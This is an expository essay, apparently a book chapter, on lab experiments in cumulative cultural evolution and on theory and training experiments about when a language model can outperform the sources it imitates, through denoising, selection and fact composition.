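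Groups can do better when their members are only partly connected. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty. Some groups worked all together, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups that split into pairs reached higher levels. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had found a similar pattern with people and learning programs that made virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and large, partly connected populations did best.

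A probable explanation is that people who can see everyone's work copy the first success and abandon other approaches. Separate pairs make different discoveries, which they can combine when members move. Separation should help most when progress depends on combining discoveries. If a single method is best, isolation would only slow its spread. A training corpus brings together text from communities that had little contact, so it may contain discoveries that nobody has yet combined.

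### Languages that pass through a bottleneck

In the experiments so far, people were trying to improve something. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested what happens when people try only to copy. They invented an "alien" language with 27 random words, one for each picture of a moving coloured shape. Participants studied the words for about half of the pictures and then had to name all 27. Each participant's answers, right or wrong, became the language that the next person studied.

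Holding back half of the pictures creates a transmission bottleneck, which is a limit on how much a learner can observe or retain of what the previous generation knew. The first participants had to guess the words they had not seen, because the language was random and the other words gave no clues.

After ten generations, the languages had become much easier to learn. The average difference between a participant's words and the predecessor's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75 across the four chains. Some late participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, including the words they had not studied, because the languages had become regular. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and the words for bouncing objects depended on shape.

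The languages had also become less useful. The four chains ended with between two and five words for 27 pictures, so most words were ambiguous. Kirby and colleagues therefore ran four more chains, and whenever a word stood for several pictures, they removed all but one of those pictures from the next participant's study set. These chains kept between 12 and 23 words, and the languages still became easier to learn.

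In one of these languages, nearly every word had three parts, one each for colour, shape and motion. There were three colours, three shapes and three motions, so a learner needs only nine parts to name all 27 pictures, and can usually work out those parts from half of the pictures.

No participant designed this structure, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures. The bottleneck acted as selection, because words that learners had not seen survived if they fitted a pattern and disappeared if they were irregular. Whether this counts as a ratchet depends on the measure. Kirby and colleagues describe the change as cumulative in learnability and structure, but not in how much the languages can express. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that later experiments combined a bottleneck with use of the language between partners,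 and that these languages also became more structured and easier to learn.

If natural languages developed in a similar way, their regularities would let a learner generalize beyond the sentences it has encountered. This could help a language model as well as a child, although what people find easy to learn may not be easy for a model.

### Chains that fail to improve

Copying alone does not produce a ratchet. In an experiment that Derex and colleagues review, Kempe and colleagues asked people to resize a picture of a handaxe to match the previous participant's version. Small errors accumulated, and the picture sizes diverged between chains of participants at a rate consistent with errors of about 3.4% per copy.

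Even when people have a goal, their designs do not always improve along a chain. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) gave children aged four and five sticks and modelling clay and asked them to build something as tall as possible in ten minutes. They placed 80 children in eight chains of ten and showed each child the two previous towers. The median tower height was 24 cm at the first position and 16 cm at the tenth, but this difference could be due to chance. Another 21 children saw no towers before building, and the median height of their towers was 17.5 cm.

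Towers within a chain looked more alike than towers from different chains, which shows that the children learned from one another. Seven children in the chains built towers taller than the comparison group's tallest, which was 32 cm, and one of these towers reached 59.5 cm. But the children who came after them did not keep these gains.

Children of this age can copy a better design than they would invent. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (Reindl, Apperly and colleagues, 2017), an adult showed children a tower on a tripod base, a design that no child in the comparison group built. Four of the 50 children who saw it copied it in full, and several others made smaller versions. The children in the chains may have failed because nobody invented the tripod for them to copy, or because they had no chance to test several towers and keep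 the best. Caldwell and colleagues warn that negative results are especially hard to establish with chains. Another task might also have suited the children better.

Adults can also stop improving on the designs they inherit. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had 1,000 people design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Each person saw the previous design briefly, redrew it from memory and then had four practice hunts to improve its length and width. Another 250 people only redrew arrowheads from memory, to show which shape people found most intuitive. Arrowheads scored 950 on average when the best design was close to that shape and 856 when it was furthest away. In general, the chains stopped improving after about three generations.

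A simplified version of their model explains why. Suppose practice moves a design a fraction $k$ of the way towards the best design $d^*$, while memory pulls it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the intuitive design $m$. The chain settles where these balance:

$$d = m + \frac{k}{k+\lambda}(d^* - m)$$

In the experiment, designs settled about a third of the way from the intuitive shape to the best one, so memory's pull was about twice as strong as that of practice. As copying becomes more accurate, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the chain's designs approach the best one. This may be why the wheel chains, in which people passed on exact settings, came so close to the maximum.

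A better solution introduced from outside may not help for long. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers inserted an algorithm into chains of people who were solving a planning task. The algorithm lacked a bias that people have in how they explore options. Performance improved at first, but later generations did not keep the gain, and people copied the algorithm's solutions less often than equally good human ones.

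### What a few generations can show

Chain experiments can show which conditions are enough to produce improvement in a small task over a few generations, such as exact copying with feedback or a visible record of who did well. They can't show that human history depended on the same conditions. Högberg and colleagues point out that laboratory participants face little variation and work for a reward unrelated to the task, whereas people who made bows and arrows needed them to get food.

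Mesoudi and Thornton noted that the experiments also cannot show what a person could invent alone. The students who worked on the wheel, for example, could read, and most had probably studied some physics.

The tasks also have limits that the experimenters set in advance. Nobody can sort six images with fewer than five comparisons, and the wheel has a top speed. The chains could therefore get better at using phenomena already in the task, which is Derex's Type I accumulation, but they could not add new ones. Students in Lille, for example, could not replace the wheel with something faster.

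## Proofs about when an imitator can outperform its sources

In the transmission chains that improved, people tested the designs they inherited or chose whom to copy. A language model in pretraining can do neither, because developers adjust it only to match the text, so it is not obvious that it could outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues and Abreu and colleagues prove when such a learner can and cannot. The proofs are short, and what they imply for real models depends mostly on their assumptions.

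### The definition of transcendence

Suppose that $k$ sources answer questions. Source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and each answer earns a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. $R(f_i)$ is the source's average score on a test. A model $\hat f$ learns from the answers of all $k$ sources, and Zhang and colleagues say that it achieves transcendence if

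$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model transcends its sources if it beats the best single source over the whole test, even if it loses to each source in that source's best subject. Suppose a lawyer scores 95% on law and 20% on cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. A model that scores 85% on both transcends them, although each would beat it in their own field.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) separates four grades of "superhuman". A computer's error could be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answers, the error of the best person, or the error of whoever is best on each question. Zhang and colleagues' definition corresponds to beating the best person. Beating whoever is best on each question is much harder, and closer to what people usually mean by an ability that no author has.

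### Why a perfect imitator is only average

Zhang and colleagues give their imitator unlimited data and let it fit any pattern, so imperfect training can't explain a failure. The loss in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If every source answers every question equally often, those frequencies are the average of the sources' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

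At temperature one, the model's expected score is a sum of the scores of the possible answers, each multiplied by its probability. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is their Proposition 1. If three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a perfect imitator of all three scores their average, 0.6. More data or a larger model can't help, because the imitator already matches the text exactly.

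The result depends on the model giving one sampled answer at a time. It doesn't apply to Cunningham's simplest mechanism, in which the computer reports the average answer. If two people estimate the height of a 100-metre tower as 90 and 112 metres, the average is 101, which is closer than either estimate. An imitator at temperature one would answer 90 half the time and 112 the other half, so on average it would be as inaccurate as the people it learned from.

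### Low temperature as a vote

Now suppose a question has five possible answers. Among the sources, the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and each of the four wrong ones has 0.15. At temperature one, the imitator is right 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so the imitator's accuracy is

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2 + 4 \times 0.15^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 0.64$$

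As the temperature approaches zero, the imitator always gives the most common answer, and its accuracy reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the sources. The right answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not a majority, and here it wins with 40%.

Their Proposition 2 states that the imitator beats the best source at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the top answer would beat that source. The threshold depends on how good the best source is. In the example, any temperature below one is enough if all the sources score 0.40, but if one of them scores 0.70, the temperature has to be below about 0.44.

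The vote can also be among one person's own answers. In their Proposition 3, a single source answers at random some of the time and correctly the rest of the time. If the person answers at random three-quarters of the time, the right answer has probability 0.40 and each wrong one 0.15, as in the example. An imitator of this person can therefore become perfect at low temperature. But this works only if the person's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who has misremembered a date will probably write the same wrong date whenever it comes up, and more of that person's writing will not correct it.

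Voting can also produce the right answer when only one voter knows it and the rest guess. Zhang and colleagues consider specialists who are always right in their own field and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and five possible answers, the imitator gives the right answer a probability of 0.28. The specialist who knows it contributes 0.10, and guesses by the other nine contribute 0.18. Each wrong answer gets only 0.18, so the imitator is always right at low temperature, while each specialist scores 0.28 on a test that covers all ten fields equally.

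The margin is small, though. If the nine guessers give the same wrong answer a third of the time instead of a fifth, its probability rises to 0.30 and it becomes the most likely answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often do favour the same wrong answer.

Lowering the temperature makes the imitator worse when the most common answer is a shared misconception. Suppose the right answer still has a probability of 0.40, but one wrong answer has 0.50 and the other three divide the remaining 0.10. An imitator that always picks the most likely answer is then never right. A real test would contain both kinds of question, so the last column of the table assumes scattered mistakes on 70% of the questions and a shared misconception on the other 30%.

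| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared misconception | 70% scattered, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

*Accuracy of a perfect imitator when the right answer has a probability of 0.40.*

In the mixed test, the imitator outperforms its sources at low temperature even though it gets the same three in ten questions wrong every time. A high overall score can therefore hide complete failure on some set of questions, and asking those questions again would produce the same wrong answers.

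A vote can only select an answer that somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. But a series of steps chosen by vote can form a whole that nobody has performed. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and people get each step right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a person completes the whole task without error about 1.5% of the time. An imitator that always takes the most common step could complete it without error every time, even if its training data contained no flawless performance.

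### Answers that are longer than one token

The proofs treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes most answers in several tokens and applies the temperature to each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this differs from applying the temperature to whole answers.

In the example with five answers, suppose the question asks for a year. The right answer, 2001, has a probability of 0.40, and the wrong answers 1996, 1997, 1998 and 1999 have 0.15 each. If the model writes the first two digits before the last two, it first chooses between "20", with a probability of 0.40, and "19", with 0.60, because all four wrong answers begin with "19". At temperature 0.5, it picks "20" only 31% of the time, and near zero it always picks "19". Its accuracy then falls to 0, although 2001 is by far the most common complete answer.

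A 2026 follow-up, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, proves that for any temperature below one, there is a model with two-token answers for which the two procedures almost never give the same result. In this model, one first token leads to a single likely answer, while a more probable first token leads to a great many unlikely ones.

This is a worst case, and lowering the temperature token by token often works well. In the follow-up's tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 35.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems at temperature one and 62.3% at temperature 0.25. A slower method that approximates sharpening over whole answers solved 71.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods scored 29.4%, 29.5% and 30.2%. Nobody knows how the people who wrote the training text would have done on these problems, so the gains do not establish transcendence.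 But the contrast between mathematics and science fits the theory, in which sharpening helps only if the right answer is already more probable than any other answer.

The theory gives only the direction of such gains. Zhang and colleagues use an unusual formula for temperature that applies an exponential to the probabilities. At temperature one, this formula would put accuracy in the example with five answers at 24%. Their proofs still hold because they use only the limit as temperature approaches zero, where the formula agrees with the standard one that Karan and Du give.

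### Experts who write about what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that all sources answer each question equally often. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption. For two sources $a$ and $b$, let $g(a|x)$ be the share of the text on question $x$ that comes from $a$, and let $r_a(x)$ be the score that $a$ can expect on it. Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold for an imitator at temperature one to transcend both:

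$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

The expectation is an average over the test questions. The condition requires that, overall, the source who is better at a question also writes more about it.

Suppose each of two sources scores 0.9 in their own field and 0.3 in the other's, so that both average 0.6 on a test divided equally between the fields. If 90% of the text in each field comes from its expert, the imitator's score in both fields is

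$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

The imitator beats both sources by a wide margin without a lower temperature. If each source wrote half of the text in each field, the imitator would score 0.6, as in Proposition 1. If the non-expert wrote 80% of the text in each field, the imitator would score 0.42, which is worse than either source.

To beat $a$, the imitator has to gain more from $b$'s writing where $b$ is better than it loses where $b$ is worse. To beat $b$, it needs the same from $a$'s writing. Adding these two requirements proves the theorem. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. For example, let $a$ score 0.9 in both fields, and let $b$ score 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second. With the same 90% shares, the condition holds, but the imitator averages 0.87 and $a$ averages 0.90.

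At temperature one, selection also can't raise the imitator's expected score on a question above that of the best source for that question, because the imitator's score is a weighted average of the sources' scores. The imitator that scores 0.84 in both fields is still worse than each expert in that expert's own field. The benefit of a low temperature would depend on what the expert's 0.9 means. Always taking the top answer gives a perfect score if the expert has a 90% chance of being right on every question, but only 0.9 if the expert reliably knows nine answers in ten and is consistently wrong about the tenth.

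Cunningham reached the same conclusion about expertise earlier and less formally, adding that a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 what Virgos are like, it listed their supposed traits as facts. Cunningham expects similar problems with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who write most may be the least accurate. Auditors therefore have to check the condition subject by subject, since a model's success in hydrology is weak evidence about its reliability in a field where amateurs write most of the text.

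### Combining facts that no source held together

Votes and weighted averages cannot answer a question that nobody has answered. For skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues assume that none of the test questions appears in the training text. Two models can then match the text equally well and still give different answers on the test, so a proof needs an assumption about which model training will produce. Abreu and colleagues assume a simplicity bias, meaning that the learner picks the simplest rule that fits the training examples perfectly. In support, they cite Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that neural networks favour patterns with short descriptions.

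Consider questions that join two facts, such as "Who is the mayor of the town where Ana was born?" A learner could fit the answers in its training data in two ways. It could memorize each one, which takes a table with $|D|$ entries, where $|D|$ is the number of different two-step answers in the data. Or it could store the single facts, of which there are $|F|$, and look up two in a row. If the rule for looking up twice has a fixed cost $c$, combining facts is simpler whenever

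$$|D| > |F| + c$$

Suppose 20 people were born in a town, and there are four facts about the town itself, such as who the mayor is. That makes 24 single facts and 80 two-step questions. If two sources each know ten of the births and two of the facts about the town, each can answer 20 of the questions, so the training data can contain 40 answers. That is 16 more than the number of single facts, so the learner will combine facts as long as $c$ is below 16. It could then answer the other 40 questions, which neither source can.

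If the same knowledge is instead split among four sources, each of whom knows five births and one fact about the town, each source can answer only five questions. The data then contain at most 20 answers, and memorizing them is simpler than storing 24 facts. Narrow expertise can therefore prevent skill generalization, even though skill selection depends on it. Polymaths matter disproportionately here because their writing supplies the examples of combining facts from which a model can learn the rule.

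The argument shows that the simplest rule combines facts, but not that it will combine facts from different sources. The formal version trains the learner only on two-step answers, so a table could list the town under two labels, one for each source. This table would still have 24 entries and fit the data just as well, but it would fail on all 40 questions that need facts from both sources.

Ordinary text mostly closes this gap because people also state each fact on its own and call the town by the same name. The shared vocabulary that Lupyan and colleagues emphasize thus lets a learner recognize which facts from different authors concern the same thing.

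Cunningham gets a similar result from an arithmetic model, in which the answer to a question is a sum of unknown quantities, with each quantity either added or subtracted depending on the question. Suppose the quantities are 5, 2 and 1. Two people have both seen that adding all three gives 8. One has also seen that subtracting the second gives 4, and the other that subtracting the third gives 6. Neither can work out the answer when both are subtracted. A computer trained on both people's records can, because subtracting the second quantity instead of adding it lowers the total by 4, and doing the same with the third lowers it by 2, which leaves 2.

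The inference is correct only because the effects are additive. Two drugs can be safe alone but dangerous together, and a learner that assumed their effects add up would get the combination wrong. No source would have written the right answer, so comparing the output with the training text wouldn't expose the mistake.

Writing out the intermediate step makes the problem easier. If a model first names Ana's town and then answers a question about that town, it replaces one unfamiliar question with two familiar ones. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns skill generalization into skill selection. In the example with two experts, an imitator that is right 84% of the time on each step would get both right about 71% of the time if the errors are independent.

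### Where real text departs from the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is probably that mistakes are independent. Copying is how a culture keeps its improvements, but people copy errors too. If 60 of 100 web pages on a question repeat one encyclopedia article, that article's answer wins the vote whatever the other 40 pages contain. The number of authors in a corpus therefore poorly predicts how much denoising to expect.

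Denoising and selection also require the training data to cover the test questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would have to drop this assumption to handle reasoning or composition. Coverage is a particular problem in long tasks, where each step depends on the ones before. As Cunningham notes, a slightly wrong step can put an imitator in a situation its sources never faced, where it is more likely to go wrong again. These errors work against the gain from choosing each step by vote, and the proofs do not determine which effect is larger.

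A perfect imitator at temperature one scores exactly the average of its sources under Proposition 1, but an actual model may score lower because its data and capacity are limited. Abreu and colleagues assume that simplicity means fewer entries in a table, but it doesn't have to. A network that has difficulty looking up two facts in a row might memorize answers even when their formula predicts that it will combine facts.

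Other departures make it easier to outperform people. For example, some text records observations instead of beliefs. Cunningham imagines astronomical records that contain a cycle nobody has noticed. If a model trained on them is asked where Venus will be, it should answer as an astronomer would. But if the prompt is "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model may continue with the position that the cycle predicts. The model would then contain knowledge that appears only when the request is phrased in certain ways.

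The proofs also don't cover post-training, since Zhang and colleagues consider only learning by prediction. People can often recognize a good summary or a persuasive argument without being able to write one. Training on their ratings uses this ability, which Cunningham calls tacit knowledge. Cunningham's essay discusses work by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained on ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham adds that the comparison may be unfair, because it is unclear what the human writers were aiming for.

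Abreu and colleagues' three kinds of transcendence also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model arrives at a technique whose ingredients no source had. Discovery is hard to separate from combination, because a mathematical proof can be a long combination of known steps and still be a discovery. But in the argument about two-step questions, the question already specifies which facts to combine. A mathematician has to find the right combination among an enormous number of useless ones, and the theory doesn't explain how an imitator would do that.

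## Training experiments with known sources

The proofs give the conditions under which an idealized imitator outperforms its sources. To test whether a real network can outperform even its best source, researchers need to know how good every source is. They cannot measure the skill of everyone who wrote the web, so they train models on restricted data, either from people whose skill is already on record or from invented sources whose knowledge the researchers choose.

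### Chess games by players below a rating cap

Online chess players have ratings that rise and fall with their results against other rated players. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and made three sets, limited to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set they trained a network to predict the record of a game one character at a time. Each network had 50 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. The training data did not include images of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

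Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead scores about 95%, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as the proofs predict.

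To see where the extra strength came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at the low temperature. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature one and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. They conclude that the extra strength came mostly from large gains in a few decisive positions. Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually sound.

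The model chose Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature one, so its play improved without becoming brilliant. This fits Zhang and colleagues' caution that denoising is not evidence of novel solutions. Many people play chess at a 1500 rating, but the model's training data included none of their games.

The vote is less literal in chess than in the proofs, because almost every game is unique after about 15 moves and the model usually has no other players' moves in the same position to count. It has to pool moves from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal states grouped positions partly by who was winning, which may be how it pools them. Even the simplest kind of transcendence therefore needed some generalization.

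The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data were not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To compare diversity, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. Choices varied most under the cap of 1000 and least under the cap of 1500.

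This evidence is suggestive at best. Players under the higher cap were also more skilled, so the comparison can't separate diversity from skill, and positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames. Another explanation is that a network of this size that plays without a board may have reached its limit, since no model clearly exceeded 1500. A small simulation supports the role of diversity more directly. Five artificial sources sorted points into classes, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers outperformed them when the sources differed widely and the temperature was low.

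### Invented experts

Abreu and colleagues invented a set of experts and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue paragraphs of simple sentences stating the experts' beliefs. They took a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the real names with fictional ones so that no pretrained model could already know the answers. Each expert believed some of the true facts and had plausible falsehoods in place of the rest, such as the wrong country for a birthplace.

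To test denoising, they gave all experts the same chance of being right about any fact. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature one. The gain can be understood as the result of a vote. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right name and the other 80 give various wrong ones. If there are 50 wrong names to choose from, each gets fewer than two votes on average.

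For skill selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert different accuracy in different fields. Overall, an expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. If an expert was right about a share $s$ of a field, each fact in that field made it into the expert's writing with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts write about a field in proportion to how well they know it. At lower values, they write more about things they get wrong. Abreu and colleagues tried values from 0.8 to 1. The model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and was nearly perfect when there were enough experts.

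Within that range of $\alpha$, an expert's share of the text can vary widely. Suppose one person knows 90% of a field and 99 others know 1% of it. The expert writes about 48% of the text on the field at $\alpha = 1$, but only about 4% at $\alpha = 0.8$, because the other 99 now write so much. The correct answer can still get the most votes if the 99 make different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues generated false beliefs in much the same way as in the denoising experiment, so voting may have contributed to this result too. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same misconception.

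These experiments also show that denoising and selection don't require cumulative culture among the sources. The invented experts, like the million diarists imagined earlier, had never read one another's work, copied a technique or improved on one. A model trained on them still outperformed every one of them by a wide margin. Copied mistakes may even get in the way of denoising.

Skill generalization worked less well. In this experiment, each expert knew a single field and wrote nothing false. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added as many as 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same expert's field, to teach the model the form of the test questions. Each test question needed one fact from each of two experts, and the model had to answer without first naming the intermediate person or place.

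The model answered 34% correctly. A guesser who knows only which names tend to go with the second half of a question would get 20%, so combining facts did help, but only modestly given that the model knew nearly all of the single facts. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-fact sentences made no difference. Accuracy passed 60% when the model could write out the intermediate step, which, as explained earlier, turns the task into skill selection.

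Accuracy also grew steadily with the number of two-fact examples. Under the argument from simplicity, more examples should help, but the improvement would probably come suddenly, when combining facts became the simpler rule. A network can evidently combine some facts while memorizing others.

### Why separately learned facts are hard to combine

A model that answers a question about a real person might only be repeating what it read, because the person and the answer may have appeared together in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out this problem and drop test questions where it could have occurred. Other researchers teach models invented facts, so that the researchers know which documents contained each fact.

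For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples. In one training document, Russ might be married to Hay, and in another, Hay might be born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the answer to a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers then tested four models on the remaining 243 couples.

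All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance unless both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt.

The models could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. After being trained on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. On average it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could state the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could have.

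In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the way a network processes a question through a series of layers. The lower layers of their small model correctly worked out the intermediate answer, such as who Russ's spouse is. The upper layers then had to look up a second fact about that person, but for many facts they had only learned to turn a finished answer into words. The model could combine two facts only if its training examples had already used the second fact as a second step. Whether the examples had also used the first fact in a combination made little difference in the end.

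A network changed so that the question passed through the same layers twice could combine facts of every kind tested. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gives a similar explanation for failures in existing models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a new fact close to the output, too late for a second step to use it. With a method that stores facts in the middle layers, models combined new facts more often than they combined facts they already knew. A small change may therefore enable a model to combine facts it previously could not, which matters if a developer has deleted dangerous information but left facts from which the model could rebuild it.

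Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ruled out fine-tuning, which adds facts to a network that has already formed, as the problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, they pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in text that joined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. For everybody else, the models got 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-fact questions.

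Accuracy on two-fact questions reached 78% for people who had appeared in text that joined the two facts. Karmim and colleagues interpret this as knowledge about those particular people, because the models never learned a general method that they could apply to the rest. Sentences that gave the birthday of "X's friend" without naming the friend improved accuracy, but sentences that also gave the friend's name did not help on their own.

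The finding about second steps seems to fit most of these results. Balesni and colleagues' models had never been trained on Hay's birthplace as a second step, whereas people on the web must often refer indirectly to well-known things like Scala. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, a fact from the second expert's field could have been a second step in one of that expert's own sentences, which may be why their model partly succeeded while Karmim and colleagues' models did not succeed at all.

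If this is right, the ratchet does matter for skill generalization. Authors who build on earlier work constantly use other people's results as steps towards their own, so a cumulative literature contains far more facts used as second steps than a million diaries would. Nobody has tested this directly, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could. It would give groups of invented experts the same facts, let the members of only some groups read and extend each other's writing, and compare models trained on the resulting texts.

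### Whether larger models close the gap

Size alone did not help in small models. Karmim and colleagues found the same 1% with 124 million parameters as with 774 million. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them an even easier task, with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt might say that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then describe two similar pairs. The model had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

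Much larger models can combine facts given in a prompt, but still struggle to combine facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off. They asked about real facts, and only used a question if the model knew every fact it required. Three leading models combined two facts from the prompt every time. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they succeeded 37% to 64% of the time with two facts, and at most 12% of the time with four or more. Even these figures may be too high, because a question's subject and answer could have appeared together in the training text, although Detkov and colleagues excluded questions where Wikidata linked the two directly.

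The strongest closed models do considerably better. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, can often answer, without writing down any reasoning, newly written questions that take four or five steps, so the gap is not a permanent limit of language models. But these questions use facts about the real world, and although some of the facts are fairly obscure, outsiders can't check which of them appeared together in the training text. Success on them therefore doesn't show how well such a model would combine two facts from unrelated documents.

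More training examples also help. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps if they see enough data, and Karmim and colleagues report that the amount required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Writing out the steps removes most of this need for extra data, so results from models that had to answer at once greatly understate what a current chatbot can do when it reasons first.

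### Combining skills during post-training

Skills differ from facts in that a program can often check whether the model used them successfully. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used such checks to study how post-training changes what a model does with strategies it has already learned. They scrambled the names of the numbers in arithmetic problems so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

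One group of models first learned from worked solutions that always went forwards through the operations, another from solutions that always went backwards, and a third from a mixture. All three groups scored about 80% on short problems. The models trained on the mixture chose a strategy at random, so they used the less suitable one half the time.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained all the models on longer problems, rewarding each correct final answer. Models with only one strategy levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy. Models with both rose to at least 95%, mostly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its worked solutions.

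This is close to what happened in the sorting experiment, where the better method spread only among people who could see scores. The models learned a range of strategies by imitation, and the reward then selected among them, which imitation alone did not do. Besides denoising, diverse sources therefore give later training more strategies to choose from.

Models seem to need practice at combining two skills in one solution, much as they do at combining facts. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill and again a reward for correct answers. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always did poorly on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. After practice with two-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved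 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after practice with ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The models learned to handle longer lists of numbers and to reuse parts of solutions in arrangements that training had not included, so practice does not have to cover every combination. They mastered solutions that split the work into two equal halves before they mastered long chains, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided arrangements.

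### Why the results don't add up to a frontier model

Each of these experiments depends on the researchers setting a quantity that nobody knows for a real corpus. Abreu and colleagues chose how independent the experts' errors were and how closely the experts kept to their own fields. Karmim and colleagues chose which people appeared in joined text. Changing such a quantity can lower accuracy from near-perfect to chance, so we can't work out how much denoising, selection or generalization contributes to a frontier model without measuring its training corpus.

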